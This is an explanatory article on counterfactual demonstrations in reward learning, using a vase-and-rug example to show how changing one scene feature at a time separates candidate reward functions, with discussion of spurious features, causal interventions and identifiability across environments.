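# Counterfactual demonstrations: finding which feature a person is careful about by changing one feature at a time

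## Learning from behaviour what a person is careful about

A counterfactual demonstration is a record of a person doing a familiar task in a scene where someone has changed one feature and left the others as they were. Its purpose is to find out which feature the person is being careful about. The idea belongs to reward learning, the part of artificial intelligence research that infers what people want from how they behave. Ordinary behaviour often doesn't show why a person is being careful, because the features that could explain it always appear together. Counterfactual demonstrations address this by changing one feature at a time, as experimenters do in other fields.

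### Rewards and side effects

An agent is a system that observes its surroundings and acts on them, such as a household robot or a program that edits files. Its policy is the rule by which it picks an action in each situation. Designers judge policies with a reward function, which scores situations by how much the person wants or dislikes them. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) sets out the standard formulation, in which the agent looks for the policy with the highest expected total score. The score depends on features, which are measurable aspects of a situation, such as the distance to a vase or whether a cup is open.

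An agent that maximises a reward function gives no weight to anything the function leaves out. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) illustrates this with an example that later papers keep using, in which a robot has to move a box across a room and a vase of water stands in its path. If the robot is rewarded only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over whenever that is even slightly quicker than going round. The broken vase is a side effect, meaning a change the agent causes that its task did not call for and that the person may mind. A side-effect penalty is the part of the reward function that lowers the score for such changes.

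A designer who thinks of the vase can write that penalty by hand. But Amodei and colleagues argued that an ordinary room has too many other "vases" for a designer to list. The robot might short out a socket or damage a wall, for example. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, explained that designers tend to leave things out because people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves, which makes the wishes a robot could violate easy to forget. Specialists also find it hard to write rewards in toy settings. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) tested an aid for practitioners in a simulated world where an agent cannot eat while it is thirsty. Earlier researchers had already watched practitioners struggle with reward design in that world.

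Penalising all change would remove the need for the list, but it gives odd results. Shah and colleagues penalised any departure from the starting scene in a simulated room with a toy train running along a track. The agent broke the train at once, because a broken train stays where it is. In another test, the train ran on batteries and the person wanted it to keep running. They also tried a second general-purpose penalty, which lowers the score when an action puts other situations out of reach. Both penalties counted putting in a battery as damage, so when the task reward did not mention the train, the agent did not keep it running under either one.

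The person minds the broken vase but not the used-up battery, and since no physical property separates the two, a learner can find this out only from the person. The same is true of how much the person minds. In the vase example in *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024), breaking a vase on a carpet is a mild side effect and breaking one on a hard floor is a severe one. The simulated robot learns the penalty from human feedback and adds it, with a fixed weight, to the reward for its task.

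Even a penalty on the right feature has drawbacks. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) studied software agents that grant one another favours, and penalised favours that harmed an absent team. In the cases set up as traps, the share of harmful favours fell from 43.9% to 24.1%. The agents also granted favours less often, with the rate falling from 77.5% to 70.5%. A penalty on the wrong feature can cause a similar loss without preventing the harm.

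### Demonstrations, corrections and comparisons

In a demonstration, the person does the task or steers the agent through it, and the agent records the behaviour. A correction is a change the person makes to the agent's planned behaviour, or to the scene, to make the behaviour acceptable. For example, the person might push a robot arm away from a laptop. A comparison query shows the person two behaviours and asks which is better. Inverse reinforcement learning is the inference of a reward function from observed behaviour, especially from demonstrations.

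*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) points out that comparisons, demonstrations and corrections are all choices from a set of options. A comparison shows the person two options. In a demonstration the person chooses from all the paths open to them, and in a correction from all the pushes they could have given, though nobody lists these alternatives. The paper's example is a small grid world with a rug, where the unknown reward depends on staying off the rug, not getting it dirty and reaching the goal. One comparison between a path over the rug and a path round it rules out every reward function that favours walking on the rug, but it gives no information about the goal because both paths end there. A single demonstration rules out more, because the person also chose that path over ones that missed the goal or grazed the rug.

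To turn such choices into numbers, a learner needs a form for the reward. The usual one is a weighted sum of features:

R(s) = Σᵢ wᵢ φᵢ(s)

Here s is a situation, φᵢ(s) is the value of feature i in that situation, and wᵢ is the feature's weight. Σᵢ means that the products of weight and value are added up over all the features. A weight is positive if the person wants the feature and negative if they mind it, and its size shows how strongly they feel. The reward of a whole path is the sum of the rewards of the situations along it. The designer supplies the features, and the learner has to find the weights. The side-effect penalty consists of the negative terms for things outside the task.

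Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced this linear form in 2000, according to *Maximum Entropy Semi-Supervised Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), and roboticists still use it. The form is flexible because a feature can be anything measurable, but the designer has to think of the right features. Separate weights for "vase broken" and "hard floor" cannot reproduce Anand and Saisubramanian's example, in which how bad the breakage is depends on the floor. The designer would need to add another feature, "vase broken on a hard floor".

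Ng and Russell also showed that behaviour alone does not determine the weights. A reward function that gives every situation the same score fits any behaviour, because it makes every choice equally good.

The second ingredient is an assumption about how people choose. The Boltzmann model says that a person picks an option with probability proportional to the exponential of its reward:

P(c | w) = exp(β R(c)) / Σ exp(β R(c′))

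The left side is the probability that a person with weights w picks option c, for instance one path through a room. R(c) is the reward of that option under those weights. The sum in the denominator runs over every option c′ the person had, including c, and makes the probabilities add up to one. The number β (beta), which is zero or larger, sets how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 every option is equally likely. Given two options whose rewards differ by 1, the person picks the better one about 73% of the time at β = 1 and about 95% of the time at β = 3. At any fixed β above zero, choices go from nearly random to nearly certain as the difference in reward grows, which seems roughly right for people.

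A learner uses the formula in reverse, to infer the weights from the person's behaviour. It starts with a prior probability for each candidate set of weights, multiplies that by the probability the candidate gives to what the person did, and rescales the results to sum to one. This raises the probability of the candidates that make the person's behaviour more likely.

Two of the model's assumptions matter for inferring caution. The model allows for a person's errors, but *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) stresses that it does not describe someone who is still learning or exploring. It also requires the right set of options, and Jeon and colleagues warned that a learner can get this set wrong when nobody has specified it. If a chair blocks the way across a rug, a detour doesn't show that the person cares about the rug, but a learner that leaves out the chair will treat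 crossing the rug as an option and mistake the detour for caution.

### The vase on the rug

For example, a robot might carry a tray across a room with a rug in the middle and a vase on the rug. A person steers the robot through the task many times and always takes it around both.

One reward function that fits this record, "protect the vase", puts a negative weight on passing close to the vase. Another, "keep off the rug", puts the same negative weight on crossing the rug. Every path that crosses the rug passes close to the vase, and no other path does, so the two functions make the person's behaviour equally likely, as does any division of the penalty between them. Further runs through the same room would not distinguish them. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) argues more generally that even unlimited feedback in one environment may fail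 to single out the true reward.

While the vase stays on the rug, the tie does no harm. The robot goes round, and either explanation gives the right path.

Suppose the person cares only about the vase, but the robot has learned to attach the penalty to the rug. If somebody moves the vase to the bare floor, nothing in the robot's reward function discourages it from brushing past the vase with the tray, and a fall on that floor does the most damage by Anand and Saisubramanian's grading. When the rug is later empty, the robot still makes a long, needless detour around it. In the opposite case, the person worries about stains on the rug, but the penalty is attached to the vase. The robot then carries its dripping tray across the empty rug and needlessly keeps well away from the vase on the bare floor. The detours do less harm than the accidents, but they may go on for longer because nothing breaks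 and nobody has a reason to investigate.

A spurious feature is one that correlated with the person's caution in the data but did not cause it. In this scene, the spurious feature is the rug if the person was protecting the vase, and the vase if they were protecting the rug.

Shah and colleagues found something similar with an algorithm that infers a reward from the state in which a person has left a room. In a simulated room with a vase and some carpets, the algorithm correctly gave broken vases a negative weight, but it also gave carpets a small positive weight because the usual paths to the door ran over them. The carpet weight did no harm in that room. In a second room, the vase stood far from any path the person would sensibly have taken, so the state of the room carried almost no information about it. The algorithm gave the broken vase a weight near zero, and the robot, whose own goal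 lay beyond the vase, walked through it.

### Spurious features in learned rewards

Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, deliberately built the ambiguity into an experiment. A simulated robot arm faces two cubes, one red and one blue, and should handle the larger one. In the training data for the picking task, the larger cube is always red, so size and colour fit the preferences equally well. The researchers trained a reward model on comparisons between runs, in which a simulated judge always preferred the run where the arm handled the larger cube. They then swapped the colours and counted how often the model still gave the preferred run the higher reward.

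When the model received numerical descriptions of the scene, its accuracy on picking fell from 98% to 54%, close to chance. With camera images it fell from 83.3% to 16.7%. A score that far below 50% means the model was mostly rewarding the wrong cube, because it had tied the reward to redness. The drop varied a lot between tasks. For pushing, accuracy on numerical input barely changed (100% to 98.7%), while for pulling, accuracy on images fell from 100% to 5.3%. Hwang and colleagues also varied the amount of data from 200 to 2,000 queries per task, and found that the standard methods improved only a little before levelling off.

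The experiment concerns which object to handle rather than which to spare, and a program supplied its preferences. It is still directly relevant to the tray and the vase, because a learner that fits weights to features works the same way whether the weight is positive or negative. The problem also arises in work on robot caution. *GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) describes a person who keeps a coffee cup away from a laptop in every demonstration. The robot may conclude that it should avoid laptops, when the person meant to keep liquids away from things that water can ruin. In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026) set a harmless cup beside a laptop, and none of the models they trained on corrections to the robot's motion singled out the laptop.

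One remedy is to have the person say what matters, as in *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025). Another is to break up the pairing in the data, and the cube experiment gives some evidence of how much this helps. The larger cube was red for picking and pulling but blue for placing and pushing. With no reasons supplied, a standard model trained on images from all four tasks scored 53.3% on picking after the colour swap, up from 16.7% for the model trained on picking alone. Training on just picking and pushing left the picking score at 16.7%, perhaps because a model that also receives a task description can keep a separate colour rule for each task.

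## What a counterfactual demonstration is, and the argument from it

To find out whether the person with the tray is protecting the vase or the rug, someone can remove the vase and watch the person cross the room again. This second run is the counterfactual demonstration. The evidence comes from comparing it with the same person's earlier run of the same task.

The rule that only one feature may change applies to the scene as the person finds it, including the width of the room and the fullness of the tray. Features that depend on the person's movements must be free to change, because they are the response that the learner wants to see. For example, the tray's distance from the rug changes as soon as the person picks another path. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, similarly separates variables whose values are fixed before a cause acts from variables that the cause can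 affect.

Holland also stresses that an effect is always relative to some alternative. Removing the vase compares a vase with empty space, whereas swapping it for a plastic copy compares a breakable object with an unbreakable one in the same place. Someone who walks round anything standing on the floor would take the short route when the vase is removed, but would still take the detour round the plastic copy. The record of a change therefore has to include what took the vase's place.

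### Similar kinds of evidence

Demonstrations in randomly varied rooms can also separate the two explanations, which further runs through the original room cannot do, but they do it more slowly than changing one feature at a time. Suppose the vase and the rug are each present on half of all days, independently. On half of the days the room contains both or neither, and the two explanations predict the same route. If the lighting and clutter also vary, two runs usually differ in several ways, and it takes an analysis of many runs to tell which difference changed the route. The advantage of random variation is that nobody has to suspect beforehand that the vase matters.

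*Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) argues for choosing demonstration scenes carefully. In *CRED*, Tung, Kumar and colleagues (2026) measured the benefit of choosing scenes for comparison queries. Their algorithm searches for the scene where the person's answer should reveal most about the reward, for instance by rearranging objects on a table. When they drew scenes at random and kept the rest of the method, the learned rewards were less accurate in all three simulated tasks. A different method with random scenes did about as well as CRED in one task, where a robot had to choose between roads, but that method's paths did not have to reach the goal. The simulated users answered questions instead of giving demonstrations, so the benefit may not be the same size for demonstrations.

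A counterfactual demonstration records what a person does. Asking a hypothetical question ("would you still go round if the vase weren't there?") takes much less effort than moving furniture, but the answer is the person's prediction of their own behaviour, made without carrying a tray or having to walk the detour.

*Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation* (Peng, Netanyahu and colleagues, 2023) uses the term "counterfactual demonstration" differently, for a run of the robot's own policy in an edited scene. In the paper's example, a robot crashes while fetching a glass mug, and the user demonstrates the right behaviour once. Software then searches for the smallest edit to the scene, such as making the mug ceramic, that would lead the robot's policy to act much as the user did. "Edited-scene rollout" is a clearer name, since the user does nothing in the edited scene. The rollout shows which features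 the robot's policy responds to, so Peng and colleagues still have to ask the user whether the mug's material should matter.

The word "counterfactual" has other uses in robot learning. In *JEDI* (2026), a counterfactual set of demonstrations shows a different task, or a different way of doing the same task. The researchers swap it in during training so that the model learns to rely on the examples it receives. *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning* (2025) uses the word for actions that an imperfect demonstrator may have intended but did not carry out. Neither use involves a person acting in a scene that someone has changed.

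### Interventions and strict counterfactuals

Taking the vase away is an intervention: it sets a feature to a chosen value from outside, regardless of what would normally determine it. Researchers write the resulting behaviour as p(action | do(feature)), and the behaviour seen when the feature happens to have that value as p(action | feature). Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Machine Learning*, explain the difference with an espresso machine. The gauge is a good guide to the boiler pressure, but breaking the gauge so that it reads zero doesn't change the pressure.

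The same difference can mislead a learner that searches old records for days without the vase. Suppose the person cares only about the vase, and the household puts it away only when small children visit, which is one day in ten. On those days the person takes the wide route 90% of the time to keep clear of the children. With neither vase nor children in the room, they take it 12% of the time. If z stands for whether children are visiting, the two quantities are:

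p(detour | no vase) = Σ_z p(detour | no vase, z) p(z | no vase)

p(detour | do(no vase)) = Σ_z p(detour | no vase, z) p(z)

The first formula weights each circumstance by how common it is on days without the vase. Children are visiting on all of those days, so the result is 0.90, and the learner would wrongly conclude that the person cares about the rug. The second weights each circumstance by how common it is overall, which gives 0.9 × 0.12 + 0.1 × 0.90, or about 0.20. A counterfactual demonstration also keeps z as it was in the first run, so on an ordinary day the result is 0.12.

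de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, brought this notation to agents that copy an expert. Once the agent acts for itself, features that used to accompany the expert's actions may stop doing so, as with a brake light that comes on only because the driver has braked. They argued that an agent can cope with such shifts if it correctly models p(action | do(feature)). Under mild assumptions, they also proved that it can do this only by learning which features cause the expert's actions.

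The computer scientist Judea Pearl uses "counterfactual" in a stricter sense, for a question about a particular past occasion. If the person went round the vase at nine this morning, the question is whether they would have taken the same path at that moment had the vase not been there. *Causality in the human niche* (2025) contrasts "what would happen if" with "all else being equal, what would have happened if". Shpitser and Pearl (2012), in *What Counterfactuals Can Be Tested*, write the second kind of question as P(Yₓ | e), where Yₓ is the outcome with the feature set to x, and e is what the observer saw.

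Kaddour and colleagues describe how to answer such a question with a causal model, which must specify how hidden circumstances affect behaviour. One first infers those circumstances from the observed run, such as how hurried the person was, then sets the feature to its new value in the model and computes the outcome under the inferred circumstances. To predict the effect of an intervention, one skips the first step and averages over the usual distribution of circumstances.

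We cannot observe the answer directly in any experiment, because the person cannot cross the same room at the same moment both with and without the vase. Holland called this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. Even complete experimental data may not answer the question. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) points out that two models can give the same predictions for every intervention but different ones for counterfactuals.

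For example, suppose a person detours 88% of the time when the vase is present and 12% of the time when it isn't, and that their mood on each occasion is a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. In one model, they detour when the number is below 0.88 if the vase is there, and when it is below 0.12 if it isn't. In another model, the rule with the vase is the same, but without it they detour only when the number is above 0.88. Both models fit the two percentages. But if the person detoured on an occasion when the vase was there, the chance that they would have detoured without it is about 14% under the first model and zero under the second.

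Inferring a reward function doesn't require settling this. It requires information about how the person's choices depend on the vase in general, and the two percentages are the same in both models. So despite their name, counterfactual demonstrations are interventional data about one person.

Comparing two runs by the same person requires further assumptions. Holland names two. Temporal stability means that the response does not depend on when the test takes place, and causal transience means that the first test does not affect the second. A light switch usually satisfies both, but a person carrying a tray may not. By the second crossing they may be tired, in a better mood, or aware that the tray is steadier than they feared. They may also keep to the long route because they have just walked it. *Counterfactual Realizability* (Raghavan and Bareinboim, 2025) takes the strict view that repeating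 an experiment on the same person amounts to testing a new person whose hidden state is unknown.

Putting the vase back for a third crossing helps to rule out order effects. If the person goes round again, tiredness or growing confidence becomes a poor explanation, because it would have had to reverse just as the vase returned. Another way to avoid order effects is to test separate groups of people, one with the vase and one without. Charness, Gneezy and Kuhn (2012) report in *Experimental methods* that the two designs sometimes give the same result and sometimes do not. Separate groups don't suit a robot that has to learn what one person wants. Holland notes that when effects vary, the average effect may be irrelevant to a particular individual. For example, if half of a group protects vases and the other half protects rugs, the group's average describes none of its members.

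### The vase and the rug in numbers

The Boltzmann model shows how much one counterfactual demonstration can reveal. Let β be 1, and let the detour lower the person's reward by 2. Under hypothesis V, the person minds the vase, and passing it lowers their reward by 4. Under hypothesis R, they mind the rug, and crossing it lowers their reward by 4.

With both in place, the short route costs 4 under either hypothesis, so the probability of a detour is:

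P(detour) = e⁻² / (e⁻² + e⁻⁴) ≈ 0.88

Each detour is as likely under V as under R. After ten of them the odds between the two hypotheses are where they started.

When someone takes the vase away, the short route has no penalty under V, and the probability of a detour falls to e⁻² / (e⁻² + 1), or about 0.12. Under R the short route still has a penalty of 4, and the probability of a detour stays at 0.88. The person would therefore take the short route with probability 0.88 under V and 0.12 under R. If they do take it, that single demonstration favours V by a ratio of e², or about 7.4 to 1. A second demonstration of the short route raises the ratio to e⁴, or about 55 to 1. A learner that began with V and R equally likely would give V a probability of 88% after one such demonstration and 98% after two.

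These figures depend on how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0.5 one short route favours V by only 2.7 to 1, and at β = 0 it favours neither hypothesis. The calculation also treats the two runs as independent given the hypothesis. If the person repeats the short route mainly because they took it a minute ago, the second run adds less evidence than the formula implies.

### When features interact

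The person may be careful only about a vase that stands on a rug, perhaps because the thick pile makes it wobble. Under this hypothesis, VR, the short route has a penalty of 4 when both objects are there and no penalty otherwise. The table gives the probability of a detour in each version of the room.

| Room | V: minds the vase | R: minds the rug | VR: minds a vase on a rug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vase on the rug | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
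| Rug without the vase | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Vase on bare floor | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Neither | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

Removing the rug and leaving the vase on the bare floor separates V from VR. If the person goes round the vase, the odds of V over VR rise by a factor of 7.4, and if they walk straight past, the odds fall by the same factor. Removing the vase cannot separate the two, since both then predict the short route.

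Two features interact when the effect of one depends on the value of the other. In terms of what the short route costs the person, the size of the interaction is:

[cost(both) − cost(rug only)] − [cost(vase only) − cost(neither)]

The first bracket is the effect of the vase when there is a rug, and the second is its effect when there is none. Under V the result is (4 − 0) − (4 − 0) = 0, and under R it is also 0. Under VR it is (4 − 0) − (0 − 0) = 4. As with the vase broken on a hard floor, the designer has to supply a combined feature to represent this interaction. Measuring it generally takes all four rooms, and each further feature doubles the number of rooms needed.

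The nineteenth-century philosopher John Stuart Mill allowed for such cases in his method of difference, which Holland quotes. If a phenomenon occurs in one instance but not in another, and the two differ in only one circumstance, that circumstance may be the cause or only "an indispensable part of the cause". A person who takes the short route once the vase is gone has shown that the vase was needed for their caution, but the rug may have been needed too.

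Ngui and colleagues included an interaction of this kind in one of their experiments. The robot should keep away from a laptop while it carries an open cup, but its path doesn't matter when the cup is closed. They trained several models on examples of how strongly the preference applied along the robot's path with an open cup, and on an equal number of "no preference" examples with a closed one. One of the models had no input for the properties of objects, so it couldn't distinguish the cups and learned the same aversion for both. Two models that represented the scene as a graph of objects could distinguish them, and came close to zero error for the closed cup.

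### The argument by premises

The inference from a counterfactual demonstration rests on four premises:

1. Only one feature of the scene changed between the two demonstrations.
2. The person noticed the change and believed it.
3. Their preferences stayed the same.
4. Their behaviour changed.

If all four hold, the feature matters to the person's caution, either alone or together with other features.

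The main objection to the first premise is that real changes rarely alter only one feature. Shpitser and Pearl acknowledge that physical interventions can have unintended side effects, but defend the clean, single change as a useful idealisation, like a derivative in calculus. For example, removing a vase full of water also removes the risk of soaking the rug, so someone who went round the vase only to protect the rug might then cross with a dry tray. Removing the vase can also open a gap that was too narrow for the tray before, in which case the new option could explain the change of route without any appeal to the person's preferences.

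The second premise can fail because people overlook changes, and sometimes notice them without believing them. If the person never saw that the vase had gone, something else, such as chance or impatience, must have caused the switch to the short route. The person responds to the scene as they perceive it, and experimenters can sometimes change that without changing the real scene. Raghavan and Bareinboim describe auditors who edit the colour of cars in traffic footage to test whether an automated system tickets some colours more readily. The car and its speed stay the same, and only the colour reaching the system changes. Similarly, a convincing replica of the vase would let the person with the tray see the same scene while the real vase was safe elsewhere.

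The third premise can fail because of the order effects already described, or because the person may infer something from the change itself. Someone who sees that the household has cleared away its vase might conclude that the room no longer needs special care, and stop protecting the rug as well.

The fourth premise needs a standard for what counts as a change, because people's behavior varies without any visible cause. In the numerical example, a person who minds only the rug still takes the short route 12% of the time. Repeating both conditions reduces the risk of mistaking such a lapse for an effect.

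Someone could also accept all four premises but question what "matters" means. A wet-floor sign makes people walk round a patch of floor, and they stop doing so when someone takes the sign away. The sign causes their caution, but they are worried about slipping. A robot that learned a penalty for passing signs would not avoid a wet floor that had no sign. A counterfactual demonstration shows that a feature is a cause of the person's behaviour, but the learner still has to work out whether the person cares about that feature or treats it as a warning of something else.

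### Why no change is weaker evidence

Unchanged behaviour does not show that the feature is irrelevant, because hypotheses other than V and R also predict a detour. If V and R were the only hypotheses, that conclusion would be fair, since a detour without the vase favours R by the same 7.4 to 1.

The person may mind either object, so that the short route has a penalty of 4 whenever the vase, the rug or both are there. They will then detour 88% of the time if only the vase or only the rug is removed. Each test on its own suggests that the removed object was irrelevant, even though the person cares about both.

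Strong caution about one feature can also hide caution about another. If crossing the rug carries a penalty of 8 and passing the vase adds 4, removing the vase lowers the probability of a detour from 99.995% to 99.75%. Nobody would see that difference in a handful of runs, even though the vase matters as much as it did under V.

Lowering the penalty for the detour from 2 to 0.5 weakens the evidence in a different way. A person who minds only the vase will still go round the empty rug 38% of the time, because going round is little trouble. One short route now favours V by about 21 to 1, but one detour favours R by only about 2.6 to 1. A test in which caution is little trouble can give strong evidence that the changed feature matters but only weak evidence that it doesn't.

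Finally, the person may care about the feature but not have paid attention to it. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, give each feature its own β, which represents how much attention the person paid to it. In their model, behaviour depends on each feature only through the product of its β and its weight. When that product is close to zero, the demonstrations cannot show whether the person was indifferent to the feature or inattentive to it. Their robot therefore names the feature it is unsure about and asks for new demonstrations with that feature in mind.

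## How much varied environments can reveal about a reward, and which to choose next

Removing the vase from the rug separates two explanations already in mind. A learner without such a short list must consider every reward function the person might have. Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning have studied how far the learner can narrow these down by watching the same person, called the expert, in several environments.

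An environment in this work consists of the states a person can be in, the actions they can take, and the dynamics, which are the probabilities that each action leads from one state to another. A new wall in a maze changes the dynamics, because a step that used to reach the next square no longer does. The reward is separate from the environment and stays the same across environments.

### Why one environment is not enough

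Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, built on a test that Ng and Russell had found for whether a policy is optimal. Let R be a list of scores, one for each state, and let a reward that arrives t steps later count for γᵗ of its value, where the discount factor γ (gamma) lies between 0 and 1. A policy π is optimal exactly when every action a satisfies:

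(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹ R ≥ 0

P_π holds the probabilities of moving between states under the policy, P_a holds them for action a, and I is the identity matrix. The product (I − γP_π)⁻¹ R gives the long-run score from each state under the policy. The inequality therefore requires that taking any other action once and then returning to the policy never raises the long-run score. Amin and Singh write K(E, π) for the set of rewards, within some upper and lower limit, that satisfy the inequality for the policy they observed in environment E.

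Amin and Singh call part of the uncertainty in K representational unidentifiability. Scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4 lead to the same behaviour in every environment as scores of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, so the choice between them is only a choice of units. A constant reward fits any behaviour, so it also belongs to every K. Amin and Singh fix the units by rescaling each reward to run from 0 to 1, and they don't require a method to recognise an agent that is indifferent to everything.

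Experimental unidentifiability is the uncertainty that further experiments could remove. It arises when different rewards fit the behaviour seen so far but would lead to different behaviour in another environment, as with the vase and the rug. In Amin and Singh's example, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to a square x. It may want only x, or it may also want a square y a little and pass through y when that adds no steps. Observing the agent in a maze with different walls shows that it values y. Observing it in another maze shows that it gives up x for y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4 steps away.

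A perfectly optimal agent reveals only which action is best. An agent that follows the Boltzmann model also reveals how much better it is, through the frequency of its choices, but one environment still leaves the reward open. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, proved this for an agent that picks each action with probability proportional to exp(Q/λ). Q is the action's long-run score, and λ (lambda) is the inverse of β. Suppose the learner knows the exact probability π(a|s) of every action in every state. Then for any function v of the states, however arbitrary, the following reward produces exactly that policy:

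f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s, a) v(s′)

T(s′|s, a) is the probability that action a leads from state s to state s′, and the sum runs over all states s′. With 10 states and 4 actions, the reward consists of 40 numbers. The policy has only 30 independent numbers, since the fourth probability in each state follows from the other three, so 10 of the reward's numbers remain undetermined. In the tray room, for instance, a learner could suppose that the person loses some reward on stepping into the doorway and regains it on stepping out, plus enough extra to make up for the delay. The loss and gain cancel, so the person walks exactly as before.

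However, Cao and colleagues showed that one environment can determine the reward up to a constant if the reward depends only on the state, not the action, and the agent's choices link all the states closely enough. Even then, the learner gets a score for each state, not a weight for each feature, so it can't tell whether the person is careful about the vase or the rug.

### How each experiment narrows the set

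After seeing the agent in two environments, the learner keeps only the rewards that lie in both sets, because the true reward must be in each. In the tray example, let v be the penalty for passing the vase and r the penalty for crossing the rug, each between 0 and 4, and let the detour carry a penalty of 2. Assume for now that the person always takes the better route. The possible pairs (v, r) form a square with an area of 16, and each demonstration rules out part of it.

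| Room | Person's route | What follows | Area left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vase on the rug | Goes round | v + r ≥ 2 | 14 |
| Rug without the vase | Crosses | r ≤ 2 | 6 |
| Vase on bare floor | Goes round | v ≥ 2 | 4 |

The first two rooms show that the vase matters to the person (unless r is exactly 2), but it may matter very little. A vase penalty of 0.1 and a rug penalty of 1.95 would fit both demonstrations. The third room shows that the vase penalty is at least 2. If somebody then lengthens the detour around the vase until its penalty is 3, either choice the person makes will halve the remaining area.

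Amin and Singh used repeated halving to find every state's score in a world with d states, assuming the experimenter can choose any dynamics. To find the best state, the experimenter pairs up the states and gives the agent two actions in each, one that keeps it there and one that moves it to the partner state. If the agent stays, its current state is worth at least as much as the partner. One environment tests all the pairs at once and eliminates half of the candidates, so finding the best state takes about log₂ d experiments. Finding the worst state takes about the same number.

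The experimenter then makes the best and worst states inescapable. In every other state s, the agent can either stay forever or gamble on an action that leads to the worst state with probability α and to the best with probability 1 − α. If the best state scores 1 and the worst 0, the gamble is worth 1 − α. An agent that gambles at α = 0.5 shows that s scores at most 0.5, so the experimenter sets α to 0.75 in the next environment to find out whether the score is above or below 0.25. Each experiment halves the range of possible scores for all these states at once.

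Finding every score to within ε (epsilon) therefore takes O(log(d/ε)) experiments, meaning the number grows at most in proportion to the logarithm of d/ε. With 100 states and an accuracy of 0.01, it takes seven experiments to find the best state, seven to find the worst, and seven more to estimate the other scores.

The number is low partly because the experimenter sees what the agent would do in every state, so each gambling experiment yields 98 answers. A person who walks through a room once shows their choices only along one path. Nobody can build rooms that offer such gambles, and Amin and Singh call unlimited control unrealistic. But the procedure proves that experimental unidentifiability comes from the choice of experiments, and that an experimenter with enough freedom could eliminate it.

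### Choosing from a limited set

Amin and Singh proposed a greedy rule for choosing from a fixed set of environments. In each round, the learner considers, for each environment, every behaviour that some remaining reward would make optimal, and finds the one that would rule out the smallest volume of rewards. It then picks the environment where this guaranteed reduction is largest.

In the tray example, suppose the learner has seen only the vase on the rug, which leaves an area of 14. Removing either object is guaranteed to cut that area by at least 6. Another run through the original room, or a run through a room with neither object, might not reduce it at all. The greedy rule therefore leads to changing one feature and keeping the other, even though nobody built that idea into it.

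The rule has a performance guarantee because experiments have diminishing returns. An experiment rules out fewer rewards when earlier experiments have already ruled out many. Suppose an ideal strategy can guarantee a certain reduction in the volume of the set of possible rewards with n experiments. Amin and Singh proved that the greedy rule comes within ε of that reduction after n ln(V/ε) experiments, where V is a bound on the starting volume. If the ideal strategy needs 5 experiments, the greedy rule needs at most 35 to come within a thousandth of V. A small volume doesn't guarantee small errors, because the remaining set can be long and thin, with almost all the weights known closely and one that could still take a wide range of values.

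They tested the rule on a 10 by 10 grid where the experimenter could build walls. In each simulation, one random square was worth 10 to the agent, five were worth 1, and the rest were worth nothing. The error was the largest difference between the true and estimated score on any square. When the learner had the agent's full policy in only one maze, the error stayed above 5, even for the best of 100 random mazes with the best setting of the inference method. The error fell to 0.27 after 25 mazes chosen by an approximate version of the greedy rule. With the better of two ways of drawing mazes at random, it was still 0.97 after 25 mazes, a level the greedy rule reached after 16.

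An error of 0.97 is almost as large as the error from missing one of the lesser squares entirely, so the random mazes had revealed the main prize but not reliably the lesser ones. Side effects are often like those lesser prizes, in that they matter to the person less than the task does, and many environments give the person no reason to show that they matter at all.

### When two environments are enough

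For agents that choose actions in proportion to exp(Q/λ), Cao and colleagues proved that two environments can be enough to recover the reward up to a constant. Their formula for the reward holds in each environment, with a separate unknown function v. Because the reward is the same in both, the two expressions must be equal for every state and action. With 10 states and 4 actions, this gives 40 equations for 20 unknown values. Two environments are enough when these equations determine both v functions up to added constants, and they call such environments value-distinguishing.

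The condition requires that actions have different enough consequences in the two environments. Sometimes it is enough to keep the dynamics the same and observe agents with different discount factors, so that one cares more about the distant future.

Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned the condition into a test a computer can run. The learner puts the dynamics of both environments in one matrix and checks that its rank (the number of independent columns) is one less than twice the number of states. In 100 random trials with 18 states and 5 actions, the two environments passed every time. Two versions of a 100-square grid also passed when they differed only in how often a move went in a random direction, 40% of the time in one and 20% in the other.

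Identifying the reward is harder in practice, because the theorem assumes that the learner knows the agent's choice probabilities exactly. Cao and colleagues warn that the equations can be badly conditioned, so that small errors in the probabilities cause large errors in the reward. Estimating the probabilities takes many observations. For example, someone who takes the detour 88% of the time has a 53% chance of taking it in all of five runs, and someone who takes it 80% of the time has a 33% chance, so five runs hardly distinguish them.

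### Choosing where the current estimate would do worst

*Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* selects environments by how much the learner's uncertainty could cost there. The learner holds a belief, which gives each candidate reward R a probability P(R). In an environment T, the Bayesian regret of a policy π is its expected shortfall under that belief:

BR(T, π) = Σ P(R) [V*(R, T) − V(R, T, π)]

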